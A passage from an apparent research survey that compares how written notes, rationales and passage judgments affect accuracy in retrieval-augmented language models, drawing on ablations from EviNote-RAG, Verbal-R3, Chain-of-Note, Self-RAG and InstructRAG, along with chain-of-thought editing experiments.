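Perhaps the most important difference is what the tests measured. The trace helped most with deciding when to refuse and with citing passages, which depend on rules that a model can learn from a few hundred examples. NoisyBench mostly measures whether solutions are correct. On the nearest equivalent in the trace study, single-truth recall, supervised training brought no consistent gain either. The findings are therefore compatible, since supervised training on judgments can teach a model a procedure for handling evidence, but neither study gives much reason to expect it to make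 the model better at finding the answer.

### A reward for notes that lead to the answer

*EviNote-RAG* also rewards written evidence but checks it differently. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, can search up to five times. After each search, it can write a note that keeps only the information it needs, marking key facts with one symbol and uncertain ones with another. Notes are optional because the model trained better when it could choose whether to write them.

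A small language model then estimates whether the last note entails the correct answer, meaning that the answer follows from the note. For the bridge question, it would receive the claim "1964 is the answer to 'When did the Forth Road Bridge open?'" A note giving 1964 as the opening date should score close to 1, while a note placing the bridge in Scotland should score close to 0. If *E* is this score, the total reward for output in the right format is

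- 1 + E if the answer is correct
- 0.1 + E if the answer is wrong but the note marks key and uncertain facts properly

and zero otherwise. A correct answer with a fully supportive note therefore earns 2. The formula also has an odd consequence. A model that writes a perfect note about 1964 but answers "1890" earns 1.1, slightly more than a model that answers "1964" after a useless note.

A more serious problem with this reward is that the judge compares the note with the answer without access to the passages. A model that has memorized the date could write "The Forth Road Bridge opened in 1964" when no passage mentions it, and still receive full credit. The reference reward in NoisyBench's companion method is stricter because it compares the model's text with a known piece of evidence. But it needs that evidence for every training question, while the entailment reward needs only the correct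 answer.

*EviNote-RAG* reports its results in F1, which here measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one. Relative to its base model, F1 rose by 0.093 (20%) on HotpotQA, 0.151 (40%) on Bamboogle and 0.256 (91%) on 2WikiMultiHopQA, all of them multi-hop sets. The HotpotQA figures imply a base score of about 0.47, well above the 0.371 listed for untrained Qwen2.5-7B with retrieval, so the base model had presumably had some training too. The gains are for the complete method, which combines writing notes, marking uncertainty and the entailment reward, so they can't be credited to the reward alone.

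### Leaving the judgment to a separate model

In the methods so far, one model both judges the passages and answers the question. *Verbal-R3* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) splits these tasks between two models. One writes the search queries and the answer. The other, the reranker, reads each passage, scores its relevance from 1 to 5 and writes an annotation explaining how it bears on the query. The answering model receives the annotations of the three highest-scoring passages out of fifteen, instead of the passages.

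The reranker has 3 billion parameters and was trained by imitation on about 380,000 passages annotated by gpt-oss-120b. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 98.5% of the annotations reasonable. The answering model was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and proper format. The reward did not depend directly on the annotations, so the model learned to rely on them only as far as they helped it answer.

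Because the judgments come from outside the answering model, they are easy to replace. Park and colleagues first did this with Search-R1, a model already trained to search by reinforcement learning. They later trained their own answering model with and without annotations. The scores are exact match, averaged over seven question sets.

| Answering model | What it read | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
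| Search-R1 3B | Original passages | 38.75 |
| Search-R1 3B | Paraphrases by gpt-oss-120b | 37.78 |
| Search-R1 3B | Annotations by gpt-oss-120b | 41.92 |
| Verbal-R3 3B | Reranked passages in full | 42.73 |
| Verbal-R3 3B | Annotations of the reranked passages | 45.36 |

Paraphrasing lowered the score, so the gain doesn't come from putting the passages in a style closer to the model's own. Annotations also helped when the search had succeeded. On questions where GPT-4.1 judged the necessary evidence to be present, Search-R1 answered 69.0% correctly with the original passages and 74.1% with annotations.

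But the annotations could contain more than a judgment. Park and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b to fill logical gaps in the passages, and a model that size can answer many of the questions from memory. If a passage about the Forth Road Bridge omitted the date, an annotation might supply it. Some of Search-R1's gain could therefore have come from facts the larger model added. This is less of a concern for the complete system, because the 3-billion-parameter reranker can recall far fewer facts.

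The last two rows of the table give the best estimate of what the annotations contribute, since both versions used the same reranking. The complete system beat Search-R1 by 6.6 points, but this lead shrank by 2.6 points when the answering model trained on full passages instead of annotations. The remaining 4 points came from better passage selection and perhaps from differences in training. The annotations added 4.8 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 0.9 on Natural Questions and 0.7 on HotpotQA.

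A stronger answering model seems to benefit less from the reranker. When an untrained Qwen2.5-32B wrote the answers, adding the reranker raised average F1 from 50.3 to 51.9 and increased computation by about 14%.

The relevance scores do poorly on BEIR, a standard benchmark for ranking search results. Using the new reranker to reorder keyword search results lowered the average score from 38.5 to 36.5, while MonoT5, an older reranker of the same size, reached 44.7. Yet when each system searched once and then answered, the new reranker led to more correct answers than MonoT5, 30.2% against 27.7%. Park and colleagues suggest that ranking benchmarks don't reliably show how useful a reranker is for answering questions. The training data may also explain the difference, because the reranker learned only from Natural Questions and Wikipedia passages, which resemble the question-answering tests much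 more than they resemble BEIR's financial and scientific texts.

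## Whether the answer depends on the note being written

The usual argument for reading notes is that writing them improves the answer that follows. A rival view is that the model learns during training to tell useful passages from useless ones, and no longer needs to write notes once trained.

### Training with notes and answering without them

The best evidence for the rival view comes from Chain-of-Note's own experiments. To save the time it takes to write notes, Yu and colleagues tried hybrid training. The model spends half its training time on examples with notes and half on examples with only the answer, with a different prompt word for each kind. At test time it always gets the direct-answer prompt, so it writes no notes and takes 0.61 seconds per question, the same as the answer-only model.

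The hybrid model was slightly less robust than the note-writing model, but it beat the answer-only model at every noise ratio. Yu and colleagues think that it takes notes implicitly in its hidden states. The hybrid model answers from the standard prompt, so its lead over the answer-only model can't be due to the note-writing model's extra instruction to disregard irrelevant passages.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain survives, because the paper's text describes the loss as slight but gives no figure. A loss that is small relative to the score can still be large relative to the gain. When 40% of the passages are noisy, for example, notes add only about two points, so losing one point would remove about half the gain.

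If *S* is the score of the answer-only model, *H* that of the hybrid and *C* that of the note-writing model, the total gain splits into two parts:

C − S = (H − S) + (C − H)

H − S estimates the training-time effect and C − H the answer-time effect, but both estimates have confounds. The hybrid model had less practice with notes than the note-writing model, so part of C − H may come from the difference in training. A cleaner test would give the hybrid model the same questions with both prompts, but Yu and colleagues used only the direct-answer prompt. Part of H − S could come from a general improvement in Llama-2's reading after practice with GPT-4's notes, apart from any skill at judging passages. Training another model on GPT-4 summaries that never mention relevance could test this.

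Hybrid training has a forerunner outside retrieval. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), a small model learns two tasks from the same inputs, and a prefix tells it whether to write the answer or the rationale. Its training loss is

L = L(answer) + λ · L(rationale)

where λ sets the weight of the rationale task. At test time the model gets only the answer prefix.

### Judging passages as a side task

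In an older design, the judgment cannot affect the answer at answer time because the model produces it as a separate output. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi, 2021), which has the same first author as Self-RAG, starts from a system called FiD. In FiD, an encoder turns each passage into numerical representations and a decoder writes the answer from all of them. The paper adds a second decoder that labels each passage as evidence or not. The loss is again a weighted sum, here of the answer loss and the labelling loss.

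The answer decoder does not receive the labels as input, so learning to label passages can improve the answers only by changing the shared encoder during training.

Most question sets don't mark which passages are evidence, so Asai and colleagues found examples by removing one passage at a time. If a model fails to answer 1964 only when the road bridge passage is missing, that passage counts as evidence. If it answers 1964 only when the railway passage is missing, the railway passage counts as misleading. They combined these examples with human annotations from Natural Questions and trained a separate model to label the rest. That model sees the correct answer, while the answering model must predict the labels without it.

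The side task helped on all three sets in the ablation. Removing it lowered exact match on Natural Questions from 47.9 to 46.9, accuracy on the fact-checking set FaVIQ-Ambig from 69.6 to 67.8, and F1 on a dialogue set from 17.9 to 16.9. On the Natural Questions test set, the full method beat FiD by 1.5 points, about as much as notes added for Llama-2 on the same test. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the base models and numbers of passages differ, but a gain of this size is possible without writing any judgments.

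There is less evidence that the side task helps most when passages are hard to judge. Asai and colleagues counted a question as easy if both their model and FiD could answer it from the top search result alone, and as hard otherwise. They conclude that their method is more effective on hard questions. On FaVIQ-Ambig, their model's lead was 1.7 points on hard questions and 1.1 on easy ones. But on hard TriviaQA questions, FiD scored higher in their table, with 37.1 against 36.0 for their model.

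*Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar side task with Llama-2 7B. Each question comes with four inputs: a useful passage alone, and the same passage paired with either a distractor, an off-topic passage or a false one. An extra layer on the model learns to classify which of the four it was given, while the model learns to answer, mainly from whichever input it currently handles worst. The whole method improved exact match and F1 under various kinds of noise, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the side task, so the 2021 ablation is better evidence for it.

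### Putting the rationale after the answer

Another way to keep a rationale from influencing the answer is to train the model to write the answer first. The program can then stop the model as soon as it has answered.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) compared the two orders in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. They fine-tuned three small models (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) on three sets of multiple-choice questions, two on common sense and one on elementary science. They also tried rationales with the words in random order. As in InstructRAG, the model that wrote the rationales saw the correct answers. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and question set.

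| Target text in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9 |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.9 |
| Answer, then rationale | 73.2 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 32.7 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 72.0 |

In all nine combinations, the models gained most from rationales that came after the answer and so couldn't affect it. The order of the words in these rationales hardly mattered, so the models can't have been learning to reason step by step from them.

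The content of the rationale did matter. When Wadhwa and colleagues replaced it with the 15 tokens that most influenced the answer in an earlier model, the average was 74.2, slightly higher than with full rationales. When they used 15 words similar in meaning to the answer, the average was 64.8, no better than answer-only training. The useful tokens seem to be those that link the question to the answer. For the Forth Road Bridge, these might be "road", "opened" and "1964".

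This is strong evidence that rationales can work entirely through training, but the setting is far from retrieval because the models had no passages to judge. The models also have at most about two billion parameters and might be bad at writing rationales, which would hurt them only when the rationale comes first. Accuracy collapsed when models wrote shuffled rationales before answering, which shows that what a model writes first can affect its answer, even if a model trained differently could do without writing a rationale first.

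### Multi-hop questions, where writing helps more

A recent result suggests that writing matters more when a question requires several facts. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on multi-hop questions with a fixed set of passages. Their full format consists of a plan, a list of the passages to use as evidence, the reasoning and the answer. They also tested shorter formats, and scored the answers by exact match.

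| What the model writes | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained: answer only | 31.43 | 53.38 | 51.01 |
| Untrained: reasoning, answer | 38.41 | 60.12 | 60.80 |
| Untrained: plan, reasoning, answer | 39.11 | 58.38 | 61.07 |
| Untrained: plan, evidence list, reasoning, answer | 35.83 | 56.47 | 57.87 |
| Trained: answer only | 49.95 | 59.80 | 60.34 |
| Trained: reasoning, answer | 48.02 | 62.64 | 75.60 |
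| Trained: plan, reasoning, answer | 51.86 | 63.81 | 76.62 |
| Trained: plan, evidence list, reasoning, answer | 53.13 | 64.06 | 78.23 |

The untrained rows are the most useful here because they all use the same model weights, so the differences can only arise at answer time. Without training, writing out the reasoning added 7 to 10 points. After training, it added 15 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA but lowered the score on MuSiQue by 2.

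The evidence list is the part most like a passage verdict, and it contributed much less. It lowered the untrained model's scores by 2 to 3 points, perhaps because the longer format is harder to follow. After training, it raised scores by 0.3 to 1.6 points. That gain might not come from writing the list, since training with the list also rewards the model for citing the right passages.

These results count against the view that all writing is dispensable, but they are weaker evidence about judgments. The trained rows also can't separate the two effects, because the answer-only format earned no reward for reasoning or citations. A test like the one in hybrid training, where a model learns from full traces and then answers without them, is still missing.

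### A test that edits the note

Hybrid training tests whether a model can answer well without writing notes. A model that can may still rely on notes when it writes them. To test for that reliance, a researcher has to change the note and see whether the answer changes.

Let A(d, n) be 1 if the model answers correctly when it has passages *d* and the researcher has replaced its own note with *n*, and 0 if it answers wrongly. Let N(d) be the note the model would write by itself, *n′* an altered note and *d′* an altered set of passages. Averaged over many questions, there are two quantities to measure:

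note effect = A(d, N(d)) − A(d, n′)

passage effect = A(d, N(d)) − A(d′, N(d))

The first changes the note and keeps the passages. The second changes the passages and keeps the note.

In the bridge example, the model writes a note accepting the 1964 passage and rejecting the 1890 one. The altered note swaps the verdicts: "Passage 1 gives 1964 but concerns a different bridge. Passage 2 gives 1890, which answers the question." The passages stay the same, and the model finishes the output from the altered note.

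- If it answers 1890, the note has changed the answer.
- If it answers 1964, it has overridden the note. It could have reread passage 1 or remembered the date, or it could have picked up "1964" from the altered note, which still mentions it.
- If it answers "unknown", the edit has had an effect, but perhaps only because the note and the passages now conflict.

To measure the passage effect, the researcher restores the original note and changes the date in passage 1 to 1974. If the model answers 1974, it took the date directly from the passage despite its note. An answer of 1964 could come from the note or from memory.

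The model's memory complicates both halves of the test. One solution is to use three different dates, such as 1974 in the passage, 1981 in the note and 1964 in the model's memory. The date in the answer then shows which source the model followed. Researchers need to record that date, because a correctness score would not distinguish 1974 from 1981.

The same notation can show how much of the damage from noise passes through the notes. If *d* is a clean set of passages and *d′* a noisy one, the loss in accuracy splits as follows:

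A(d, N(d)) − A(d′, N(d′)) = [A(d, N(d)) − A(d, N(d′))] + [A(d, N(d′)) − A(d′, N(d′))]

The first bracket is the loss from having worse notes with the same passages, and the second is the loss from having worse passages with the same notes. Suppose accuracy is 80% with clean passages and 60% with noisy ones, and 65% when the model reads clean passages but has the notes it wrote on the noisy ones. Then 15 of the 20 lost points pass through the notes and 5 bypass them. (The numbers are invented.)

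A large note effect would not prove that notes make a model more accurate. A model that has learned to copy its answer from the notes will follow a swapped verdict, even if it would have answered just as well without notes. Measuring the benefit requires comparing A(d, N(d)) with the same model's accuracy without a note.

Nobody seems to have run this test on a model's own notes about retrieved passages. Mishra and colleagues supplied correct notes in the prompt, and Self-RAG's tokens affect the answer through a ranking formula, so neither is such a test. *CUE-R* (2026) removes, replaces or duplicates a passage and examines how the model's trace and answer change. But the model writes a new trace each time, so the passage's effect on the answer through the trace can't be separated from its effect by other routes.

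### What happens when researchers edit written reasoning

The closest experiments on a model's own writing concern reasoning without retrieval. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic problems that every model had solved. They cut each model's reasoning at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, made an edit there and let the same model continue.

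The researchers used seven kinds of edit. The two harmless ones were a correct step from another model and a paraphrase of the reasoning so far. Two others added noise, either random characters or a Wikipedia paragraph. The other three added a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. After each edit, they sampled eight continuations and counted the model as robust on a problem if at least five reached the right answer.

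Most models recovered almost every time. Edits near the start did more damage, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy after up to five wrong steps, separated by some of the models' own reasoning.

In another experiment, one model continued reasoning that a different model had begun. The result depended mostly on which model finished, and little on the quality of the reasoning in the first third of the text. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it took over from the 1.5-billion-parameter model after an edit, but the small model was robust on 67.1% when it took over from QwQ-32B.

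The models often recovered by expressing doubt. After a false fact, for example, one wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. Von Recum and colleagues found that 15.3% of sentences in unedited reasoning expressed doubt, and that this share rose sharply after most edits. To test whether doubt helps, they added the word "Wait" after the edit on the logic problems. This raised robustness by 20.5 points when the edit was an unrelated train of thought at the 10% mark, but by at most about 3 points for the other kinds of edit.

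Paraphrasing did the most consistent damage, even though it kept the meaning. It removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the more confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. The comparison is a little unfair, because the paraphrase rewrote all the reasoning up to that point, while the other edits changed only the latest step. Still, the wording of earlier text evidently influenced the result, and a test that swaps verdicts would miss that influence.

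Recovering from a stray Wikipedia paragraph also lengthened the reasoning, by more than 50% in every model and by 665% in the smallest.

These recovery rates are high partly because every model could already solve all the chosen problems. Jia and Mu (2026) used problems with a wider range of difficulty in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They also changed one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary instruction-following model from Google.

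| Question set | Accuracy without edits | Share of edits that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Edits misled the model more often on questions that were harder for it, and difficulty mattered much more than the kind of edit. The edits to GSM8K changed numbers and operations while those to the other sets changed claims, so Jia and Mu also swapped the two kinds. Changed claims misled the model on only 6.5% of attempts on GSM8K, while changed numbers misled it on 64.5% of attempts at harder arithmetic.

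The figure for BIG-Bench Hard may be somewhat too high. Human annotators reclassified 40% of a sample of its supposed errors as cases where the model had ignored the edit. A model may also get a hard question wrong on a second attempt for reasons unrelated to the edit. But continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused more of the inserted words than those that ignored the edit, as one would expect if the edit had misled the model.

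Within MMLU, the share of edits that led to errors ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. If notes on passages behave similarly, a model would override a wrong note about a famous bridge but follow one about an obscure bridge. Retrieval matters most for obscure subjects, so a test on well-known facts could make notes seem less necessary than they are. But the passages remain in the input, which gives the model another chance to find the right answer. Training matters too, since edits led to errors much less often in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to check its own work.

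### Edits to rewritten passages

One study, *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2026), does edit text about retrieved passages, but a large model writes that text by condensing the passages for each question, and a different model, the reader, answers from it. This can raise F1 by tens of points on multi-hop questions. The rewrite contains the correct answer about 80% of the time, although the gain is usually attributed to better organization of the evidence.

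Li and colleagues removed the correct answer from the rewrite and ran the reader again. As a placebo, they removed other words of the same length. Across twelve combinations of models, rewriting methods and question sets, removing the answer lowered F1 by 28 to 64 points more than the placebo did. When a rewrite lacked the answer, adding it at the start raised F1 in ten of the twelve combinations, by up to 9.7 points. Adding it in the middle usually lowered F1.

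So the readers depended heavily on the rewrite, especially on the answer string in it. But they received the rewrite instead of the passages, so once the answer was removed, they could recover it only from memory or by inference. In Chain-of-Note the passages stay in the input, so the same edit to a note would probably do less damage. The edits also removed a fact rather than a judgment of the passage. A note that contains "1964" might help mainly by repeating the date close to where the model answers, whether or not the note judges the passage correctly.

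*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) supports this worry. A written rationale in a model's input still helped after it was scrambled, as long as short runs of neighboring words stayed together. Questions needed much longer intact runs to keep their meaning. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so the rationales contributed something specific, though perhaps only a few telling word combinations. In the bridge test, the swapped note puts "1890" next to "answers the question". A model could pick up that phrase without following the rest of the verdict.

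The work on rewrites also shows how sensitive these tests are to wording. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, when Li and colleagues replaced the answer in the rewrites with a standard mask marker, the reader scored 4.1 points higher than with the original passages, which suggested that the rewrites helped by more than containing the answer. When they used four other replacements, such as the word "thing", the reader scored 3.3 to 7.8 points lower than with the originals. Anyone who edits notes should therefore try several wordings of each edit, along with a placebo that changes the text but not the verdict.

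### Why recovery is good for accuracy and bad for the argument

A model that recovers from a corrupted note is more useful than one that doesn't, because models write wrong notes by themselves. But the more reliably it recovers, the weaker the case that the note determines the answer. Suppose a share *q* of a model's notes are right, and let *g* be its accuracy after a right note and *b* its accuracy after a wrong one. Then

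accuracy = q · g + (1 − q) · b

and, if the difference between *g* and *b* is due to the notes,

note effect = g − b

Raising *b* increases accuracy and shrinks the note effect. With *q* = 0.85 and *g* = 0.9, a model that mostly follows its wrong notes (*b* = 0.2) has an accuracy of 79.5% and a note effect of 70 points. A model that usually answers correctly despite a wrong note (*b* = 0.7) has an accuracy of 87% and a note effect of 20 points. Nearly everyone would prefer the second model, except those who want notes to control the answer.

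However, a model that recovers may still need to write. After the swapped note, it might write "Wait, passage 1 is the one about the road bridge" and then answer 1964. It has rejected the edited note, but its answer may depend on the new judgment it has written. If it answers 1964 without comment, the view that writing is unnecessary looks stronger.

Researchers find these two cases hard to tell apart in practice. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the continuations into silent bypass and explicit correction. The model labeled between 4.0% and 89.2% of recoveries and other non-errors as silent bypass, depending on how they worded its instructions. Their count of wrong answers didn't have this problem.

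A test on reading notes could avoid the sorting by ending the edited notes with the words that introduce the final answer, so that the model has to answer at once. If it still gives 1964, it can't have relied on a judgment written after the edit.

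## How much of the gain comes from judging passages

Even if a model relies on the text it writes, the gain may not come from judging passages. Practice at writing explanations could improve the model's answers in general, the training data could suit the test better, or the scoring could favor longer outputs. Some of the gain in Chain-of-Note may have another source, since notes raised Llama-2's score by 2.7 points even when every passage was relevant and there was nothing to filter out.

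### Rationales written without the passages

The most direct evidence comes from InstructRAG's ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method. Wei and colleagues produced the training rationales in several ways, trained a model on each version and tested each model on PopQA and ASQA.

In one version, the writer model received the question and the correct answer but no passages, so it had to explain the answer from what it had learned in training, without judging any passage. For the bridge question, it might write that the Forth Road Bridge carries road traffic across the Firth of Forth and opened in 1964.

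Another version did nearly the reverse, using verdicts with almost no explanation. A program searched each passage for the correct answer as a string. It then filled in a template that labeled only the matching documents as relevant, or none if nothing matched, followed by the answer.

The percentages below are the share of the full method's gain over answer-only training that each version kept.

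| Training text | PopQA | Gain kept | ASQA | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61.0 | – | 43.8 | – |
| Template with string matching | 59.6 | −27% | 46.3 | 66% |
| Rationale, writer saw no passages | 64.5 | 67% | 45.2 | 37% |
| Rationale, writer saw no answer | 65.2 | 81% | 46.4 | 68% |
| Rationale, writer saw both | 66.2 | 100% | 47.6 | 100% |

On PopQA, two thirds of the gain remained when the writer had no passages to judge, and verdicts without explanations did worse than no verdicts. On ASQA, only 37% of the gain remained without passages, while 66% remained with verdicts alone. The gain therefore seems to come more from explanation on PopQA and more from judgment on ASQA.

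### Why the two question sets disagree

String matching probably gives worse verdicts on PopQA. Its questions ask for a single fact about an obscure subject, such as a person's occupation, and a word like "politician" appears in passages about many other people. Wei and colleagues attribute the template's poor results to such false matches. If they are right, the PopQA score is some evidence that the model learns from the content of judgments, since wrong verdicts would be unlikely to do harm otherwise.

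Removing the passages hurt ASQA's rationales more than PopQA's, which may be because ASQA's questions are ambiguous. A good answer to "When did the Forth bridge open?" gives both 1890 and 1964 and says which bridge each date belongs to. A model that sees only the two dates when writing the rationale could easily mix them up. A PopQA rationale usually has only one fact to explain.

The disagreement could also be partly chance. The PopQA test has 1,399 questions and the ASQA test has 948, and Wei and colleagues report one score for each version. If the no-passages score on PopQA were one point (14 questions) higher or lower, the share kept would be 87% or 48%. The same shift on ASQA would give 63% or 11%, so the two ranges overlap.

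Several other things differ between the versions besides the presence of judgments:

- The learner still has the passages in its input. A rationale that mentions road traffic and 1964 matches passage 1 much better than passage 2, so the learner can pick up which passage to use even though the rationale never says so. A defender of written judgments can fairly argue that the 67% includes some of this.
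- A writer without passages makes more mistakes. Llama-3-8B answered only 22.8% of PopQA questions correctly from memory, so its unaided explanations of obscure subjects probably contain many false statements. These could account for some of the lost gain, which would then have nothing to do with missing judgments.
- On PopQA and ASQA, the prompt told the writer to include all correct answers. The prompts for the other three question sets did not. A model trained on such rationales may learn to name several candidates, which raises its score on both sets.
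- The texts differ in length. A filled-in template is two sentences, while a written rationale can be a paragraph.

The results are similar for the version of InstructRAG without fine-tuning. With two example rationales in the prompt, Llama-3-8B scored 64.2 on PopQA and 44.7 on ASQA. When the writer of those rationales had seen no passages, it scored 64.1 and 44.3, still above the 63.1 and 42.6 it scored when the examples had bare answers. The prompt always leaves out the examples' passages, so the model could only learn a way of responding from them. Changing the writer had a larger effect on ASQA, where rationales from a 70-billion-parameter model raised the score to 47.9. That is a gain of 3.2 points, compared with 2.1 from replacing bare answers with rationales.

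### Why longer outputs score higher

Substring accuracy favors long outputs, partly because they have more chances to include the accepted wording. If the accepted answer is "4 September 1964", a model that writes only "September 4, 1964" gets no credit.

The other is that a long output can name several candidates. Suppose a model gives its candidate answers the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, from most to least likely, and exactly one candidate is right. If the probabilities are well calibrated, an output that names the first *m* candidates passes with probability

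p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ

If 1964 has a 0.6 chance of being the correct answer and 1890 has a 0.3 chance, an output that names only 1964 will contain the correct answer and pass 60% of the time, while one that names both dates will pass 90% of the time. This especially affects written judgments, because a good judgment often names the answer it rejects.

In 2023, Asai and colleagues concluded that long answers had inflated one baseline's score on ASQA. The baseline wrote nearly 100 tokens per answer, while ChatGPT wrote about 40. Asai and colleagues cut the limit for all baselines from 300 tokens to 100.

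Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers to Natural Questions, which allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of scoring.

| Llama-3-8B with passages | Substring accuracy | Correct according to GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.8 | 64.5 | +7.7 |
| Untrained, two example rationales | 62.1 | 67.6 | +5.5 |
| Answer-only training | 56.6 | 65.1 | +8.5 |
| Training on rationales | 65.7 | 69.7 | +4.0 |

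The gap between the two trained models falls from 9.1 points to 4.6 when GPT-4o grades the answers instead of string matching. Every model scores higher under GPT-4o, but the one trained to give bare answers gains the most, apparently because string matching had rejected many of its correct answers over their wording. GPT-4o may also have rejected some rationales that only mention the right answer in passing, but how many can't be determined from the totals.

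Defenders of rationales can reply that 4.6 points is still about 166 of the 3,610 test questions, too many to attribute to chance. They can also cite Chain-of-Note, which raised Llama-2's scores on exact match, a measure that doesn't reward extra words.

The judge may even have been too strict with the rationales. It rejected the one about Catherine Tishem's birthplace for contradicting itself, but would have accepted "Norwich" alone. But a confident explanation might also persuade a judge to accept a doubtful answer. Showing the judge only the final answer would avoid both problems.

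GPT-4o scored answers only on Natural Questions, and the ablations cover only PopQA and ASQA, so it is unclear how much of the 3.5-point gain from rationales written without passages would remain with better scoring.

### What changed in Self-RAG's ablations

The main worry with Self-RAG is the training data. Asai and colleagues ran their ablations on a version of the 7B model trained on a smaller set of 50,000 examples. The first three rows below show separately trained models. The other rows show the full model with changes made only at answer time.

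| Version | PopQA | PubHealth | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45.5 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
| Trained without passages | 43.6 | 67.8 | 31.0 |
| Trained without the critic | 42.6 | 72.0 | 18.1 |
| Reads only the top passage | 41.8 | 73.1 | 28.6 |
| Ranks answers without the support score | 44.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |
| Searches only when the model outputs "yes" | 28.3 | 72.6 | – |
| Never searches | 24.7 | 73.0 | – |

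Missing reflection tokens alone can't explain why the version without the critic scored 18.1 on ASQA, 14 points lower than the full method. That version also trained with the top search result attached to every example, including those that needed no search, whereas the full method trained on supporting passages the critic had picked out. The version trained without passages apparently had no reflection tokens either, yet it scored 31.0. This test used only 150 questions, so the smaller differences in the ASQA column amount to two or three questions.

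On PopQA, the tokens seem to help only by selecting an answer. When the full model read just the top passage, it scored 41.8, slightly below the model trained without the critic. Letting it choose among several passages added 3.7 points. Some of that gain could come from reading more passages, since each is another chance to find the answer. A control that chose among the same candidates by text probability alone would separate this effect from the effect of the tokens. Removing only the support score lowered the result by 1.4 points.

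The clearest result is on PubHealth, where the full model scored 73.5 with passages and 73.0 without them. Judging passages at answer time can therefore hardly explain why Self-RAG beat the fine-tuned Llama-2 by 8.1 points on this set in the main results. Most of the training benefit didn't depend on reflection tokens either. Adding passages to the training data without the tokens raised the score from 67.8 to 72.0, and the full method raised it to 73.5.

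One of the token judgments, whether to search, was poor. When the program searched only if the model called for it, PopQA accuracy fell to 28.3, close to the score with no search. The model evidently didn't call for a search on most of these obscure questions, but the default threshold was low enough to trigger one anyway.

The amount of data also matters. The model trained on the full set of about 150,000 examples scored 54.9 on PopQA, 9.4 points above the 50,000-example version, although other settings may have differed between the two tests. Asai and colleagues give good evidence that data doesn't explain everything, since the fine-tuned Llama-2 improved much less with the same increase in data. More data seems to have helped mainly when it came with passages and tokens, but we can't tell from this comparison which of them mattered.

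### Self-RAG retrained on Llama-3

Wei and colleagues retrained Self-RAG, which raises the data question again. RetRobust is included below because it is trained on mixed passages without any judgments. All scores use string matching.

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultiHopQA | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG, Llama-2 7B | 55.8 | 68.9 | 42.4 | 35.9 | 30.0 |
| Self-RAG, Llama-3 8B | 55.8 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 32.9 | 36.9 |
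| RetRobust, Llama-3 8B | 56.5 | 71.5 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 40.5 |
| Answer-only training, Llama-3 8B | 61.0 | 73.9 | 56.6 | 56.1 | 43.8 |

A much better base model hardly helped Self-RAG on any test except ASQA. Wei and colleagues suggest that these tests require domain-specific knowledge, which Self-RAG couldn't get from its released training data.

That explanation fits the PopQA and TriviaQA results well. RetRobust was also trained on the data released with its paper, and it trailed answer-only training by almost as much as Self-RAG did on these two sets. So the reflection tokens probably didn't cause Self-RAG's shortfall there.

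Differences in training data explain Self-RAG's shortfall less well on other datasets. Self-RAG's mixture includes 15,535 examples from Natural Questions, yet it fell 13.8 points short on that set. The mixture also includes 3,897 examples from ASQA, nearly as many as the 4,353 that Wei and colleagues used, and Self-RAG still fell 6.9 points short. Scoring may explain part of the gap on Natural Questions, because Self-RAG learned to give short answers there and substring accuracy penalizes those. On ASQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, reading one passage at a time makes it harder to combine facts.

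Self-RAG's released critic could also have labeled each set's own questions without GPT-4. Until someone runs that experiment, the retraining shows that Self-RAG's 2023 recipe is a poor choice for Llama-3 on these tests, but it provides little evidence about reflection tokens themselves.

### Comparisons that hold something constant

A few recent studies control for one of these factors at a time. Mishra and colleagues trained models with and without a trace on fairly closely matched examples, but the outputs with the trace were about ten times as long.

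Outside retrieval, *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025) compares rewarding only the answer with rewarding only the reasoning, for the same number of training steps. Rewarding the reasoning gave higher scores on all eight of the code, preference and reasoning tests considered here, by between 0.6 and 5.7 points. This supports the view that feedback on written reasoning helps beyond the effect of additional training. However, the two methods may have used different amounts of computation, because longer outputs require more computation per step.

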